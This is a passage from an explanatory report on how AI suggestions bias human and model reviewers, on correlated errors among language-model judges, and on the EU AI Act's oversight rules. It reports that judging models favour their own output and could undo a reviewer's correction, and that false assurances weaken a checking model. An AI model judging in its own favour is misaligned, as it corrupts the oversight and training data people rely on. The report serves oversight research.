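The company can then estimate how many real mistakes got through. If moderators correctly overturned 210 real mistakes in the same month and caught 70% of them, the model made about 300, and about 90 entered the training data. With the 70% replaced by either end of its interval, that last number would be about 56 or 134.

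A hundred seeded errors are far too few to judge individual moderators. With 20 moderators, each gets only five, and a moderator who catches 70% of errors in the long run would catch two or fewer of her five about one time in six.

All of this assumes that reviewers catch real mistakes as often as planted ones, which is doubtful. People who invent errors tend to invent noticeable ones. Judging by the experiment with emissions figures, a company that planted only typing errors would report a catch rate of 82%, but its reviewers would catch only about 57% of errors if half were typing errors and half were broken rules. A company also can't plant mistakes that its own staff don't recognise as mistakes, and those are the ones a model and its reviewers are most likely to share.

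Planting errors also makes errors more common. Experiments on visual search, including work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If a model is wrong once in 200 posts and the company adds another error in every 100, moderators may become more alert. That improves the labels, but it makes the measured catch rate too high for any month without planted errors. Moderators may also learn to tell planted errors from real ones.

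The best errors to plant are probably the model's own past mistakes, taken from the unaided sample. The software has to intercept moderators' decisions on the planted items so that nobody loses a post because of a planted flag, and engineers have to remove those items from the data before retraining. In live medical care, even a small chance that a planted error reaches a patient may rule the method out.

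### Second reviewers

A second reviewer can catch a wrong label before the company stores it, but only if she doesn't make the same mistake as the first. She may well make the same mistake if she sees the same suggestion from the model, so she should judge the case without seeing that suggestion or the first reviewer's answer. Reviewing every case twice roughly doubles the labour. A company can save money by sending a second reviewer only a random share of cases, plus those where the first reviewer's answer looks doubtful.

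A second model costs much less, and many developers already use one model to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap, using 71 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

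*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend, because when the key is wrong, the best models may all give the right answer and be counted as sharing a mistake. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so 33% is a low baseline. Still, a company that upgrades its checking model shouldn't assume that the new one's mistakes will differ more from those of the model it checks.

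Adding more models to a panel of judges helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the nine votes therefore carried as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average error correlation could never raise this figure above 2.6.

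The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so even a unanimous panel would pass some wrong labels into training.

Kohli's equivalent figure for human annotators on the same questions was 5.8 votes, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap less. But the correct answer to each question was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would have counted as correct, and the comparison probably understates how much people's mistakes overlap.

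Choosing a checker from a different company may reduce shared mistakes only slightly, if at all. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged the same true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). How many mistakes get past both models depends on each model's accuracy as well as on how much their errors overlap, and the differences between individual pairs were much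 larger than the effect of family.

A company would do better to test candidate checkers on its uninfluenced test set and see which catches the most of its model's mistakes without disputing too many correct answers. Kim and colleagues give similar advice, because the models they used as judges overrated less accurate models.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no labels. Both models are asked, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The check can't detect the more worrying case in which both models consistently give the wrong answer.

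Models may also be biased judges. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy, and they cite earlier studies in which models favoured their own output. If a company let a model choose between its own suggestion and a reviewer's correction, the model might restore the error the reviewer had fixed.

What a second reviewer is shown can also affect its judgement when that reviewer is a model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security faults in computer code, with notes from a program that had analysed it. When a note falsely said that a safety check was in place, some models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real faults than they did with true notes. Notes that falsely said a check was missing did no significant harm, apparently because the models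 looked for the check and found it. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false, but a second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. A note saying that a moderator has already approved a label is a similar assurance and might make a checking model less careful.

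Differences between models can also help in retraining. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones that had already been trained on the task. The stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%. Gains tended to be larger when the two models' mistakes differed more at the start, though this relationship was much weaker after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. So a model doesn't have to inherit all its labellers' errors, and it may learn the most from a reviewer whose mistakes differ from its own.

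### Tried or only recommended

| Measure | Effect on the loop | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided labels in the training data | Removes the suggestion's direct influence on some labels | Simulations by Taori and Hashimoto and by Adam and colleagues |
| Uninfluenced test set | Reveals a worsening model | Google's video moderation; experiments on inflated scores |
| Provenance records | Make weighting possible | Recommendation by Pedreschi and colleagues |
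| Less weight for accepted labels | Weakens the link from labels to retraining | A similar correction in Ensign and colleagues' policing simulation |
| Seeded errors | Measure how many mistakes get past reviewers | Experiments that use planted errors to study reviewers |
| Second reviewer | Stops some wrong labels before storage | Measurements of how far models' errors overlap |

Of the work in the table, only Google's followed real reviewers through retraining, and its engineers did not measure how much the separate test labels contributed. The case for most of these measures therefore rests on simulation and reasoning about how the loop works.

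### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act mentions both automation bias and feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software for scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing credit. The high-risk category does not include ordinary content moderation.

*CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, includes two relevant articles. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. These people must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence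 later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loop. The Act's introductory text on training data, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also warns of bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. Warnings about automation bias have had mixed results, which suggests that awareness of it is a weak safeguard. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends "explainability dashboards" and set procedures for overriding a system, but the experiments on explanations give little reason to expect the dashboards to help much. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But both will have seen the system's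 proposed match, so they may make the same mistakes.

Article 15 clearly covers a model that updates itself in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a developer who retrains a model offline every month and releases it as a new version. The rules on training data would still apply to that version.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as CV-sorting software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates and notes that most of the technical standards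 meant to show developers how to comply are unfinished.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects to rules that simply require human oversight, because people often can't provide it and the promise of it makes a flawed system look acceptable. Menzies and Lustosa (2024), in *Streamlining Software Reviews*, quote his warning that such policies can end up "legitimizing the use of faulty and controversial algorithms".

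Doctors have made similar complaints. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls human oversight of medical AI "symbolic reassurance", and Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that such oversight moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In Toro-Tobon's example, a doctor judges a lump in the thyroid to be harmless, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. A doctor who overrides the tool has to justify the decision in writing and may be liable if the tool was right. Many doctors would therefore order a biopsy. If the hospital kept the doctor's acceptance of the flag as a training label, the next model would learn from a decision made out of fear of liability.

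An organisation can test oversight before relying on it. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A hospital could give its doctors several hundred past cases with known outcomes, attach wrong suggestions to some, and compare the results with those of doctors working without suggestions. It could decide beforehand how many missed errors would stop the launch. The child-welfare screeners, who overrode many faulty scores, show that some reviewers would do well on such a test.

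The reply answers only part of the objection. Reviewers who pass a test on a quiet afternoon may miss more at the end of a long shift. The hospital would also have to repeat the test because the model will change. And a good catch rate doesn't show whether an agency should use an algorithm at all, for example to predict who will commit a crime.

A 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen sets out what reviewers need for their judgement to protect patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists the commentary's four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can check most of these without an experiment. A reviewer who lacks any of them is unlikely to be an effective safeguard, but having all four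 doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. People in the tissue-sample experiments had an easy rule to apply and were completely free to reject the AI's answer, yet some repeated its mistake even after a warning.
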